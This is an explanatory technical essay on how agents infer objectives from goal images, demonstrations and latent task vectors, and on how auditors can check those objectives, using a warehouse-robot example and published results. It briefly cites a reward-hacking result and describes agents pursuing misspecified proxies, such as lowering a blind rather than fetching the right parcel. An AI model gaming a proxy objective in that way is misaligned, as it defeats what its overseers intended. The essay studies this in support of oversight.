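Suppose the owner photographs the warehouse with parcel 17 on the shelf and the window blind down. The parcel covers 100 pixels and the blind covers 1,000. The robot tries to minimize the number of pixels that differ from the photograph. Right now a different parcel of the same size is on the shelf and the blind is up, so 1,100 pixels differ.

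| What the robot does | Pixels that still differ |
|---|---|
| Puts the right parcel on the shelf, leaves the blind up | 1,000 |
| Lowers the blind, leaves the wrong parcel on the shelf | 100 |
| Does both jobs | 0 |

If the robot has time for only one job, it lowers the blind. The photograph is accurate, but it doesn't show that the owner was thinking about the parcel when approving it.

An auditor who knows the scoring rule can predict this mistake and fix the rule. If each parcel pixel counts 20 times, the penalty is 2,000 for the wrong parcel and 1,000 for the raised blind, so the robot fetches the right parcel. The auditor could instead draw an outline around the parcel and ignore every pixel outside it. The robot would then get no penalty for the raised blind, but it would also get none for breaking a window.

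A trained encoder takes this kind of arithmetic away. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot arm that plans towards goal images with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. The encoder divides each image into a 16 × 16 grid and produces 1,408 numbers for each cell, or 360,448 in total. For each sequence of actions it considers, the planner predicts the numbers that would result, adds up their absolute differences from those of the goal image, and prefers the smallest total. The arm carries out the first action and plans again. The owner can still read the photograph, but none of the 360,448 differences has a label such as "parcel" or "blind". (Some zero-shot agents turn the goal into a task vector instead, which is no easier to read.)

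The method works on real robots in laboratories that were not in the training data. The arm succeeded in all its attempts to reach a position, 65% of its attempts to grasp a cup and 25% of its attempts to grasp a box.

### What an encoder should keep

Park and colleagues require an encoded goal to keep enough information for the best goal-reaching policy and to discard noise irrelevant to reaching the goal. They prove that encoding a goal as the number of steps to it from every state meets both requirements. In the original warehouse, where both routes take two steps, the encoding of "robot at the shelf" would be 0 for the shelf, 1 for the aisle, 1 for the wet floor and 2 for the dock.

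An auditor could read that list, but a robot with a camera would need one that is far too long, so Park and colleagues train a network to approximate it. The network's encoding improved goal-reaching across 20 simulated tasks.

Even the ideal encoding wouldn't capture what the owner wants. The aisle and the wet floor both get a 1 because they are equally close to the shelf. If the blind rises and falls at random whatever the robot does, the encoding leaves it out as noise. But if the robot can operate the blind, a perfect encoder has to keep its position as part of the goal, even though the owner may never have thought about it.

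Sakib and colleagues tested whether existing encoders give more weight to the position of a robot's hand or to that of the object it has to move. In nine simulated robot-arm tasks, they placed the arm and the object separately. They then compared a hand 5 cm out of place, with the object where it belonged, to an object just far enough off target to fail the task, with the hand in the right place. Raw pixel comparison penalised the misplaced hand 6 to 35 times as heavily as the misplaced object. With three trained encoders, including V-JEPA 2's, the penalty for the hand was still 2 to 14 times as large. A fourth, CLIP, penalised the two errors equally on one task but penalised the misplaced hand more on the other eight.

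The encoders' output still contained information about the object. For one encoder, a simple formula could recover the object's position accurately enough to tell success from failure. But the distance adds up differences across the whole image, and the robot, which filled about half of the image, accounted for 72% to 79% of the total. When Sakib and colleagues let a planner test every plan in a perfect copy of the simulator, which eliminated prediction errors, the planner still failed in all 72 attempts on six of the tasks.

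Marking the target object in a goal image doesn't guarantee that the agent will attend to it. *Attacca* (Seo and Yoon, 2026) studies agents in the video game Minecraft that receive a picture with the target marked. Earlier agents had trained on pictures from the same game world they were acting in, so they could use the background as a shortcut despite the mark. Seo and Yoon took the training pictures from other worlds instead. With this and two other changes to the training, their agent completed 39% to 47.5% of short tasks without touching a wrong target, about twice the rate of the best earlier agent. An auditor can see from the mark which object the owner meant, but needs tests with different backgrounds to find out whether the agent uses the mark.

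### Similar pictures of distant places

Encoded distance can mislead a planner even when the robot is the only thing in the picture that moves. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured the encoded distance to a given goal from every point on a grid in TwoRoom, a simulated world where a dot travels between two rooms through a doorway. The distance was small near the goal, as it should be, but also in patches far away from it. LeWorldModel reached 91% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 27% of those 75 steps away, and in every failed run the dot got stuck in one area.

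*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) explains that a spot just behind a wall can look a lot like the goal, while the real route through a doorway may raise the cost at first. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) found that in TwoRoom the cost stops rising at medium distances from the goal and then falls slightly at longer ones, so the planner can score a move away from the goal as progress. Of 37 failed runs, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began.

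Singh then replaced only the distance measure, using one that had learned from recordings to estimate how many steps separate two pictures. Success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 98%. This result comes from one very simple environment, with 50 runs per test. On a second trained copy of the model, the same change raised success only from 14% to 34%, because that copy's predictions were less accurate.

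In all these runs the goal image was correct, and the error arose when software turned it into a score, much as a penalty can get lost when reward code is turned into a task vector. An auditor can look for such errors by drawing cost maps, which is easy for a dot with two coordinates but much harder for an arm with many joints. The *V-JEPA 2* study drew one slice of such a map, covering sideways and forward hand movements in a single task. The cost was lowest for a move of about 5 cm in the right direction, but the correct move was 10 cm.

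### Goal images made by machines

Often nobody can photograph the goal because it doesn't exist yet, but software can edit a photograph of the present scene to match a written instruction. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) compares nine image generators on simulated tabletop tasks. Each picture was given, together with the instruction, to the same trained robot policy, and the paper reports how often the policy succeeded. The paper's own system, SGE-Goal, is a fine-tuned open image editor that marks where the object is and where it should end up before drawing the goal image.

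| What the policy received with the instruction | One task | Five tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Real goal image | 73.6% | Not tested |
| SGE-Goal image | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| Image from Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 4.4% |
| No image | 59.0% | 0.2% |
| Image from the same open editor before fine-tuning | 50.3% | 2.6% |

On single tasks, SGE-Goal's images were nearly as useful as real ones, while the policy did worse with the untuned editor's images than with no image. The differences grew over five tasks because each generator drew its next image from its previous one, so errors accumulated.

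Some of the most photorealistic editors missed the target object or changed unrelated parts of the scene. Across the nine generators, success on single tasks had a rank correlation of 0.98 with choosing the right object and 0.03 with photorealism. This matters for oversight because people may trust a picture that looks like a photograph. The big commercial editors don't always do worse, though: on a second set of tasks, designed to resemble real robot work, Gemini came first with 12.5% and SGE-Goal second with 10.4%.

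SGE-Goal also makes mistakes, and Chatterjee and colleagues show several. An overseer with the right material to compare could see most of them. The study did not test whether people catch these mistakes, so the right-hand column is a judgement.

| Error | What an overseer needs to see it |
|---|---|
| The system marks a yellow pepper for moving when the instruction names a yellow duck | The instruction and the marked region |
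| A fork is due to go on a pot instead of to its left | The instruction and the marked region |
| A magenta block appears in a drawer that had none | The original photograph |
| The arm has moved but the block hasn't | The original photograph |
| A cloth looks transparent, in two places at once | The goal image alone |
| A neighbouring object has shifted slightly | A careful comparison, probably by software |
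| The policy gives most weight to the arm | Tests of the policy, since no picture shows it |

Even a careful check of the goal image may reveal little about what an agent will do if the agent hardly uses the image. Chatterjee and colleagues trained another policy that could work from the image alone. It succeeded on 34.7% of single tasks with SGE-Goal's images and 19.7% with the untuned editor's. When the policy also received a correct instruction, the figures were 49.3% and 46.5%. Image quality then made much less difference because the policy was relying mostly on the instruction, so an overseer would have had to audit the instruction first.

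### Correcting a goal image

If a goal image shows the wrong object, the owner can replace the image by rearranging the scene and photographing it again, or by changing the instruction and generating another, which takes SGE-Goal about 11 seconds. A person could also redraw the region where the object should end up before the system generates the image. This region affects performance, since success on single tasks fell from 73.1% to 60.1% without it. However, because the region is flat, it describes a swinging door or an opening drawer only roughly.

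Extra pictures can specify part of the route. In the *V-JEPA 2* study, an arm that had to pick up an object and put it elsewhere received three pictures: the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. It succeeded in 80% of attempts with a cup and 65% with a box. Nearby goals also make a poor distance measure less harmful. Sakib and colleagues took their 72 failed attempts and replaced the final picture with one from 20 steps ahead in a recording of the task, updating it as the robot moved. The planner then succeeded in 65 of them. This is the best case, because the recordings showed those exact tasks. The method worked because an arm that closely copies a recorded movement also moves the object.

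If the distance measure is wrong, the owner needs an engineer to fix it. Singh's repair left the encoder unchanged, while *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains the encoder so that the distance between two encoded pictures reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other. Either change affects every goal. A photograph the owner has already approved may then lead to different behaviour, so the owner has to retest old goals.

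None of these corrections can be used to forbid an action. The warehouse owner could give the robot a picture of itself in the aisle as a first goal, followed by the picture of the shelf, and the robot would usually stay off the wet floor. But if a pallet blocks the aisle, neither picture shows whether the robot should wait or cross the wet floor.

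## What objective does an agent take from demonstrations?

Unlike a goal image, a demonstration shows the route to the goal. Anyone can play back the warehouse owner's demonstration and see the robot's path through the aisle. But the agent has to infer an objective from the recording, and that objective may not exist in a form that people can read.

Some agents copy the demonstrated actions, some infer a reward function, and some zero-shot agents average the encoded states of the demonstration into a task vector.

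### Copying the actions

The simplest method trains a network to output the action that the demonstrator took in each recorded state. The warehouse robot would learn to go from the dock to the aisle and from the aisle to the shelf. This method uses no reward function, so an auditor can examine only the recordings and the network's weights.

Copying also gives the robot little guidance in situations the recordings don't cover. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a car can't drive on a highway by retracing an expert's path, because the traffic is different every time. They propose learning the expert's reward function instead, since it should still apply when the traffic changes.

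A network can also match an expert's actions without learning which evidence should control them (*PerturBot*, 2026). *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulls a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each appeared more often with one background colour. The policy based its choice of movement partly on the colour, which led to failures in front of a white background. Someone watching the demonstrations one at a time would probably not have noticed the problem.

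### Inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make observed behaviour optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the main difficulty, which they call degeneracy, as the large set of reward functions that make the same behaviour optimal. One of these functions gives 0 everywhere, so the observed behaviour is as good as any other.

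Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's test for whether a reward function fits. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and following the demonstrated policy afterwards. The reward function fits if, for every state s and every action a,

Q(s, demonstrated action) ≥ Q(s, a).

Each Q is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so every comparison rules out some reward functions. No comparison rules out the all-zero function, because it turns every comparison into 0 ≥ 0.

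More demonstrations can't rule out the all-zero reward function, because every behaviour is optimal under it. They can't determine the scale of the rewards either, but Amin and Singh regard that ambiguity as superficial because rescaling doesn't change behaviour. Ambiguity matters to an auditor when two reward functions both fit the recorded behaviour but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Demonstrations in other environments can remove this kind of ambiguity.

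A reward function can fit the demonstrations well even if the demonstrator did the task badly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, in any environment, every policy is optimal under some reward function. If the owner clips the same rack in every run, some reward function makes clipping the rack optimal.

### What the aisle recordings leave open

Suppose the robot can reach the shelf in two steps through the aisle, or in three by crossing the wet floor and an empty corner behind it. Each run ends at the shelf, where the robot receives a reward of +1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The owner records a run through the aisle.

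Let w be the unknown reward for the wet floor. The aisle earns 0.81 and crossing the wet floor earns 0.9w + 0.729, so the aisle is the best route for any w below 0.09. The recording fits the intended penalty of −1, but it also fits no penalty or even a small bonus for standing on the wet floor. Another hundred recordings of the same run wouldn't narrow the range of w, because the aisle is the shortest route anyway.

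The owner needs a demonstration in which the robot gives up some other reward to avoid the wet floor. For example, the owner could block the aisle with a pallet and steer the robot along a dry detour of five steps. The detour earns 0.59, which beats crossing only if w is below about −0.15. If the owner also closes the detour and keeps the robot waiting at the dock, the robot earns 0, which beats crossing only if w is below −0.81.

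| Wet-floor reward | Aisle run | Dry detour | Waiting at the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | Fits | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 0 | Fits | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| −0.5 | Fits | Fits | Ruled out |
| −1 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| −10 | Fits | Fits | Fits |

These results assume a perfect demonstrator. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a popular alternative, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which allows for roughly optimal demonstrators. In one common version, the probability of choosing a route is proportional to exp(β × return), so a demonstrator with a larger β chooses high-return routes more reliably.

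Under this assumption, even the ordinary recordings carry some information. If β is 10 and the wet floor has no penalty, the owner would choose the aisle over the wet floor in only 69% of runs. Ten aisle runs in a row would then have a 2.5% chance of happening, so they are evidence of a penalty. If β is 100, the owner would choose the aisle in 99.97% of runs even without a penalty, so ten aisle runs give almost no evidence of one. The recordings are identical in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from watching them which conclusion the agent will draw.

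Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for a demonstrator of this imperfect kind, recordings from sufficiently different environments determine the reward function up to a constant. Amin and Singh prove a similar result for perfect demonstrators, if the experimenter can rearrange the environment at will. They also simulated an agent in mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even their best estimate was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. In practice, a warehouse owner can move pallets but can't rebuild the warehouse for each recording, so some ambiguity about the reward will usually remain.

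### Turning demonstrations into code

Recent methods often store the inferred reward function in a neural network, which people can't read. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write the reward function as a Python program. It works from recordings of an expert and of failed or random behaviour, and unlike Eureka, it needs no separate measure of success.

The language model first reads some of the recordings and writes an initial set of reward functions. The system tests whether each function gives high scores to the expert's states and low scores to the others. It shows the model the states that a function scored wrongly, with their scores, and asks for a corrected version. The system keeps the best functions for the next round, for up to 100 rounds. In some experiments it also trains an agent on the best function and adds the agent's runs to the negative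 examples, which can expose loopholes.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, on four simulated walking and hopping bodies, and on tasks in an Android clock app. They compared it with GAIL, an earlier method that trains a neural network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the agent when the network fails. For BabyAI, GRACE used 8 expert recordings per task and GAIL used 2,000. For the simulated bodies, GAIL used 200.

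| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI: open two doors (success rate) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| BabyAI: open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| BabyAI: sort two balls into two rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BabyAI: one reward function for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Hopper (return) | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,056 |
| Humanoid (return) | 6,455 | 5,809 | 6,521 |

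GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on every BabyAI level. It did worse than GAIL on the humanoid, perhaps because language models handle the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid poorly. But GAIL needs its extra data. Sapora and colleagues found that its return on the humanoid fell to 4,772 with 10 recordings.

GRACE's functions also perfectly separated the expert's states from the others in new recordings from the clock app. This test was fairly easy because the negative recordings came from other apps, so a function could pass much of it just by recognising the clock app.

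Sapora and colleagues call the programs interpretable and verifiable, but no participant read a program, predicted what an agent would do with it or tried to correct it. The programs they print suggest that readability varies a good deal. The one for setting a timer is about 220 lines long, but its logic is easy to follow. It gives the full score as soon as the right digits are on the screen, and according to a comment, the timer doesn't have to be running. An owner who wants a running timer can find that line and change it.

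The program for Hopper is much shorter and harder to audit. It refers to its measurements only by number, such as `state[5]`, with no explanation of what they are. Its comments describe a bonus when either of the first two measurements is negative, but the code applies a penalty. A value of −1 subtracts 2.5 points, a value of +1 subtracts 2, and 0 subtracts nothing.

Writing the reward as code can make the ambiguity of the demonstrations visible, though it doesn't remove it. In the task with two doors, GRACE often produced functions that ignored the order in which the agent should open them. This may be because it learned only from the last state of each successful BabyAI run, when both doors are open whatever the order. A reader who knows that the order matters can see that the program never checks it, whereas the same omission would be much harder to find in a neural network.

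### Asking for the missing demonstration

An owner who doesn't know which parts of the objective are still unclear from the demonstrations won't know what to demonstrate next. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a system that tries to identify those parts. A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, and its reward is a weighted sum of four features: distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and how upright the cup is. Suppose someone keeps the cup upright in every demonstration but passes the laptop at very different distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup.

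The system measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrators who either attended to the feature or ignored it. If the variation looks suspicious, the system names the feature in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations. When several objects are on the table, a language model first removes features that it predicts a typical person wouldn't care about. This avoids pointless questions, but it also prevents questions about any feature the model removes by mistake.

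The system then learns from both sets of demonstrations. It relies mainly on the new ones for the named feature and on the original ones for everything else.

Twelve people tested the approach by guiding a real robot arm by hand, each under three conditions. The researchers measured, on a normalised scale, how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward.

| What the person got before demonstrating | Average change |
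|---|---|
| Only a request to demonstrate | −0.018 |
| A run showing what the robot had learned so far | −0.016 |
| A sentence naming the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The improvement is small, and it depends on how the system weighted the data. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed the sentence changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the others. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The sentence seems to have helped mainly by giving the system grounds to assume which feature the person was attending to, which justified the weighting. By design, the sentence always named the right feature, so the detection step was tested only in simulation.

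People who focused on the named feature became less consistent about the others. When the sentence named the person at the table, participants' distances from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much as without guidance, and the cup's uprightness varied 1.9 times as much. An agent that treated these as ordinary demonstrations might conclude that spilling the coffee doesn't matter.

Participants also disagreed about what the sentence meant. Some took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to stay as far from it as possible. Others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than they had been without the sentence. A person who checks only that the sentence names the right feature would miss this disagreement.

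### Correcting a demonstrated objective

Spoken explanations can supply some of what a recording leaves out. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025), 20 football players who were not programmers taught tactics by acting them out in a mixed-reality headset and explaining them aloud. A model turned each lesson into a program, which the system showed as a flow diagram and acted out. These programs specify what to do in each situation, so they are closer to policies than to reward functions. But they let people inspect what the system inferred.

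In one lesson the player moved to the side of the field and stayed near a teammate, but mentioned only the side of the field. The resulting program allowed any position on that side, including positions far from the teammate.

Most participants gave one round of corrections. Among the 12 included in the comparison, the share of the player's intended decisions that appeared in the program rose by about 17 percentage points. The program's performance scores rose by about 7 points, which could be due to chance. Seven of the 20 saw no improvement on either measure, and five said the diagrams became hard to read as they grew. One participant finished a correction with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model treated this as part of the tactic and cut the program short.

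If the agent copies actions or stores its reward in a network, the owner has to correct the data. Researchers traced the book-pulling robot's failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulling in front of a white background, and rebalancing the data raised its success rate to 84%. GRACE's functions for the two doors improved with one recording of the wrong order, labelled as a failure. Simply adding more recordings is less reliable, because extra data reduces a policy's reliance on shortcuts only when it introduces the relevant variation (*When Listening Becomes Easier*, 2026).

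An owner who corrects the data can't choose exactly what changes in the objective. A new recording shows everything the robot did, including details the owner wasn't thinking about, and the learning method determines how much weight each detail gets. The owner then has to test the agent again, both in the situation where it failed and in situations it used to handle correctly.

Some corrections that are easy to make in reward code are impossible to demonstrate, such as changing the wet-floor penalty from −1 to −10. When the shelf is worth +1 and every dry route is closed, the robot waits at the dock under either penalty, so a recording of it waiting can't show which penalty the owner intends. If someone later raises the shelf's reward to +5, the robot crosses under the smaller penalty, because crossing earns 3.6 − 0.9 = 2.7, but still waits under the larger one, because crossing would earn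 3.6 − 9 = −5.4.

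## Can a latent task vector be decoded into a reward?

A zero-shot agent converts reward code, goal states and demonstrations into a task vector, which people can't read directly. But in the most common designs, a short formula converts the vector back into a reward for any state an auditor wants to check. This decoded reward often differs from the one the owner supplied.

### How the vector steers the agent

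An encoder B gives every state s a fixed number of features, written B(s). Touati and colleagues used 50 features per state in most of their tests and 100 in a maze. For the warehouse, two features chosen by hand are enough to show how the method works:

```
shelf       ( 1,  1)
wet floor   ( 1, -1)
dock        (-1,  1)
aisle       (-1, -1)
```

The first feature separates the shelf and the wet floor from the other two places. The second separates the shelf and the dock from the other two.

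Successor features are discounted totals of these numbers over a run. Suppose the robot starts at the dock, goes through the aisle to the shelf and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the dock counts once, the aisle counts 0.9 times, and the shelf counts 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 times. The first feature's total is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, and the second's is 1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 8.2. An agent can learn these totals before anyone gives it an objective, because they involve no rewards. If the reward is later set to w₁ times the first feature plus w₂ times the second, the return of this run is 6.2w₁ + 8.2w₂. The weights (w₁, w₂) are the task vector z, and the agent picks the action whose totals, weighted by z, give the highest return.

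With successor features, someone has to decide how the agent gets its features. Forward-backward (FB) representations, the method that did best in the tests by Touati and colleagues, learn the features and the totals together. One network, F, takes a state s, an action a and a task vector z. The other network is the encoder B. Training adjusts both so that they predict where the agent will go if it takes action a and then follows the policy for z:

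discounted visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that lies in state s′, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. To get the return, multiply the visits to each state by its reward r(s′) and add everything up:

return ≈ F(s, a, z)·Σ ρ(s′)r(s′)B(s′) = F(s, a, z)·E[r(s)B(s)]

The reward appears only in the last term, E[r(s)B(s)], the average over the data of each state's reward times its features. This average is the task vector z, and the policy takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. *P-BFM* (2026), a humanoid controller that adapts its movements to the terrain, still computes z this way from sampled states.

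The task vector for a goal state g is z = B(g), because a reward of 1 at g and 0 elsewhere gives a multiple of B(g). The simplest way to get z from a demonstration is to average B over the recorded states.

### Turning the vector back into a reward

A reward function has a value for every state, while z has only d numbers, where d is the number of features. An auditor therefore can't recover the original function in general. But they can find the function of the form B(s)·w that comes closest to it. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the average squared error, gives

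w = (E[BBᵀ])⁻¹E[r(s)B(s)].

The matrix E[BBᵀ] holds the average product of every pair of features, and its inverse corrects for features that overlap. The last term is z itself, so the auditor doesn't need to know r:

decoded reward at s = B(s)ᵀ(E[BBᵀ])⁻¹z

Touati and colleagues also use this expression in training. One of their training losses pushes F(s, a, z)·z towards the return that the agent would earn under exactly this reward. The decoded reward is therefore the objective the policy practised for that vector, so an audit of it comes closer to what the agent received than an audit of the owner's code. (Whether the policy then pursues it well is a separate question.)

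For agents that use successor features, the decoded reward is the features times z. Bagot and colleagues drew this reward as a map of a small grid world, coloured from red (lowest) to green (highest), with the agent's path on top. Anyone can see from the map whether the agent is heading for the green squares and whether those squares are in the right place.

### The warehouse, encoded and decoded

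Suppose the four places are equally common in the data. The intended rewards of +1 for the shelf, −1 for the wet floor and 0 for the other two give

z = ¼ × [(1, 1) − (1, −1)] = (0, 0.5).

In this example E[BBᵀ] is the identity matrix, so the decoded reward is B(s)·z. The dock now has the same reward as the shelf, 0.5, and the aisle has the same reward as the wet floor, −0.5.

The owner might instead label only two states, the shelf with 1 and the dock with 0, and let the system fit z by regression. The equations are z₁ + z₂ = 1 and −z₁ + z₂ = 0, so z is (0.5, 0.5). This z fits both labels exactly, but the wet-floor penalty is gone and the unlabelled aisle now has a reward of −1.

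| What the owner supplies | z | Shelf | Wet floor | Dock | Aisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intended reward function | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Two labels, shelf 1 and dock 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The shelf as a goal state | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| A recording of dock, aisle, shelf | (−0.33, 0.33) | 0 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

None of these would get the robot to the shelf by the dry route. With the two labels, if the robot can stay at the shelf and keep collecting its reward, going through the aisle earns −0.9 + 8.1 = 7.2 and crossing the wet floor earns 8.1. Under the intended rewards, the aisle earns 8.1 and the wet floor earns 7.2. With the full reward function, the robot never leaves the dock, because staying there earns 5 and going to the shelf by either route earns 4.1.

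The recording also makes the dock the best place, even though the robot leaves it at once. An average ignores the order of the states, so the auditor should check how long the robot stays in each place. If this recording lasted three more steps with the robot at the shelf, z would be (0.33, 0.67) and the shelf would be worth 1. The aisle, which the owner chose for the demonstration, would then be the worst place, at −1.

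These results depend on the data as well as the encoder. If 70% of the recorded states were in the aisle and 10% in each of the other places, the intended reward function would give z = (0, 0.2), which decodes to 0.125 for the shelf, −0.5 for the wet floor, 0.5 for the dock and −0.125 for the aisle. The fit favors accuracy on the aisle, the most common state, and the dock is now worth four times as much as the shelf. An auditor who skipped the matrix and computed B(s)·z would get 0.2 for both the shelf and the dock, and would miss this difference.

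### What the features cannot represent

The set of all reward functions that are weighted sums of the features is called their span. The intended warehouse reward has one part inside the span and one part outside it:

| | Shelf | Wet floor | Dock | Aisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Part inside the span | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Part outside the span | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

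The encoding keeps the first part and drops the second, and nothing in z shows that anything is missing. Another owner, who wants the robot at the dock (+1) and out of the aisle (−1), would get the same vector, (0, 0.5), so an auditor who has only the vector can't tell which owner it came from.

A third feature equal to 1 for the shelf and the aisle and −1 for the other two places would fix this example. The intended reward would become z = (0, 0.5, 0.5) and decode perfectly. In theory, enough features remove the problem. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proves that exact FB representations have a suitable vector for any reward function. But Touati and colleagues point out that an exact representation needs infinitely many features in a continuous environment. With d features, both FB and successor features guarantee the best policy only for a d-dimensional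 family of rewards.

Di Ventura and colleagues describe this loss differently. In their analysis, a method based on successor features has a reward error because its features may not fit the reward. FB has no reward error, and its loss appears as an error in predicting which states the agent will visit. In both cases, the auditor sees a decoded reward that doesn't match the code.

Which features an agent has can matter more than how many. Touati and colleagues found that successor features failed in a maze when the features were only the robot's x and y coordinates. These coordinates describe the robot's position fully, but every weighted sum of them is a tilted plane, which is highest at an edge, so it can't single out a goal in the middle.

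An encoder can't represent anything it never receives. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) describes a real humanoid whose encoder receives only the positions and movements of its own body. A reward for opening a door, moving a cube or limiting contact forces can't be computed from that input, but the formula for z would still return a vector for it. If doors in the sampled states were open mainly when the robot's arm was stretched out, the vector would reward stretching out an arm. The mistake wouldn't show in the decoded map alone, because the map gives an open door and a closed one the same value whenever the body's position and movement are the same.

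*Latent Jacobian Steer* also notes that one vector is a single command for the whole task, so it can't express a sequence such as opening the shutter before moving the cube. Noise in the encoder's input can also cause errors. When Jeen added random noise only to the input B received from a simulated walker, the agent misidentified its task.

### Harmless differences and dangerous ones

A decoded reward can be wrong almost everywhere and still lead to the right behaviour. Touati and colleagues describe a ring of positions on which the agent can step left or right. Two features, the sine and cosine of the position's angle, are enough to produce the best policy for reaching any position. Suppose the ring has twelve positions, numbered like a clock, and the goal is at 12. The true reward is 1 at 12 and 0 elsewhere. The decoded reward is 0.17 at 12, 0.14 at 1 and 11, 0 at 3 and 9, and −0.17 at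 6. It is wrong at ten of the twelve positions, but going the shorter way round to 12 is best under both rewards. As with reward code, an auditor shouldn't reject a vector just because its decoded reward differs from the intended one.

Scaling a reward doesn't change the best policy, so most systems discard the reward's scale. *CrossBFM* (2026) explains that they rescale every task vector to a fixed length, by convention √d. In the warehouse, √d is 1.41, so (0, 0.5) becomes (0, 1.41), and so does the vector for rewards ten times as large. The auditor can still compare the decoded rewards of different places, but can't take 1.41 as evidence of a strong preference.

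Rescaling can also hide how much of the reward the encoder dropped. Suppose an owner sets rewards of 1.01 for the shelf, −0.99 for the wet floor, −1.01 for the dock and 0.99 for the aisle. Nearly all of this reward lies outside the span, so the vector is only (0.01, 0). Rescaling turns it into (1.41, 0), which decodes to 1.41 for both the shelf and the wet floor. The robot would then pursue 1% of the objective as if it were the whole objective. An auditor who has the reward code can detect this by comparing the original reward with the decoded reward before rescaling. For the intended warehouse reward, the average squared reward is 0.5 originally and 0.25 after decoding, so the encoder dropped half.

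Tu and colleagues prove a limit on how much return such errors can lose when an agent follows the best policy for the decoded reward instead of the best policy for the original. The loss is at most the largest error in the decoded reward at any state, times the sum over all states of the difference in how often the two policies visit each state. The loss is therefore zero if the decoded reward is exactly right, or if the two policies don't differ in how often they visit each state, as on the ring.

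This led them to compute z differently. Their method starts from the least-squares vector and splits the states into high-reward and low-reward groups. It then adjusts the vector to raise the lowest decoded rewards in the high-reward group and lower the highest ones in the low-reward group, while keeping the vector close to where it started. The new vectors improved performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks with graded rewards, but with FB features the success rate in one maze fell from 51.5% to 45.7%.

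The new vectors also reproduce the original rewards less accurately than the old ones, which come from least squares and so have the smallest average squared error. An auditor who judges vectors by that error would prefer the version that usually performs worse. A more useful check is whether the decoded reward ranks the important states correctly. In the warehouse, the intended reward function failed this check because it ranked the dock and the shelf equally.

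### Blurred rewards

Decoded rewards can also be too vague to check. Suppose the reward is 1 near a goal and 0 elsewhere, so that fewer than 1% of the labelled states have a nonzero reward. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) explains that the regression then gives a weight to every feature, including features that have nothing to do with the goal. Those features match the few rewarded states by chance, and their weights add noise to the decoded reward everywhere. The goal stands out less from its surroundings, so the policy gets a weaker signal.

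They call an encoder dense if most of its features are active in most states. To make it sparser, they added one line to the training code of *TD-JEPA* (2025), an earlier method that trains policies for rewards of the same weighted-sum form. The line rescales each state's features to length √d, then penalises the sum of their absolute values. With two features, (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have the same length, but their sums are 2 and 1.41. Because of the rescaling, shrinking all the features together doesn't lower the penalty, so training favours a few strong features in each state.

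| Benchmark | Dense encoder | Sparse encoder |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control, 20 movement tasks (average return) | 661 | 714 |
| OGBench, 45 navigation, manipulation and puzzle tasks (success rate) | 38.0% | 48.4% |

The sparse encoder scored higher than the dense one in all 13 groups of tasks, but other methods did better than both in some groups. On tasks with a single cube, the best method succeeded 79.4% of the time, compared with 46.0% for the sparse encoder.

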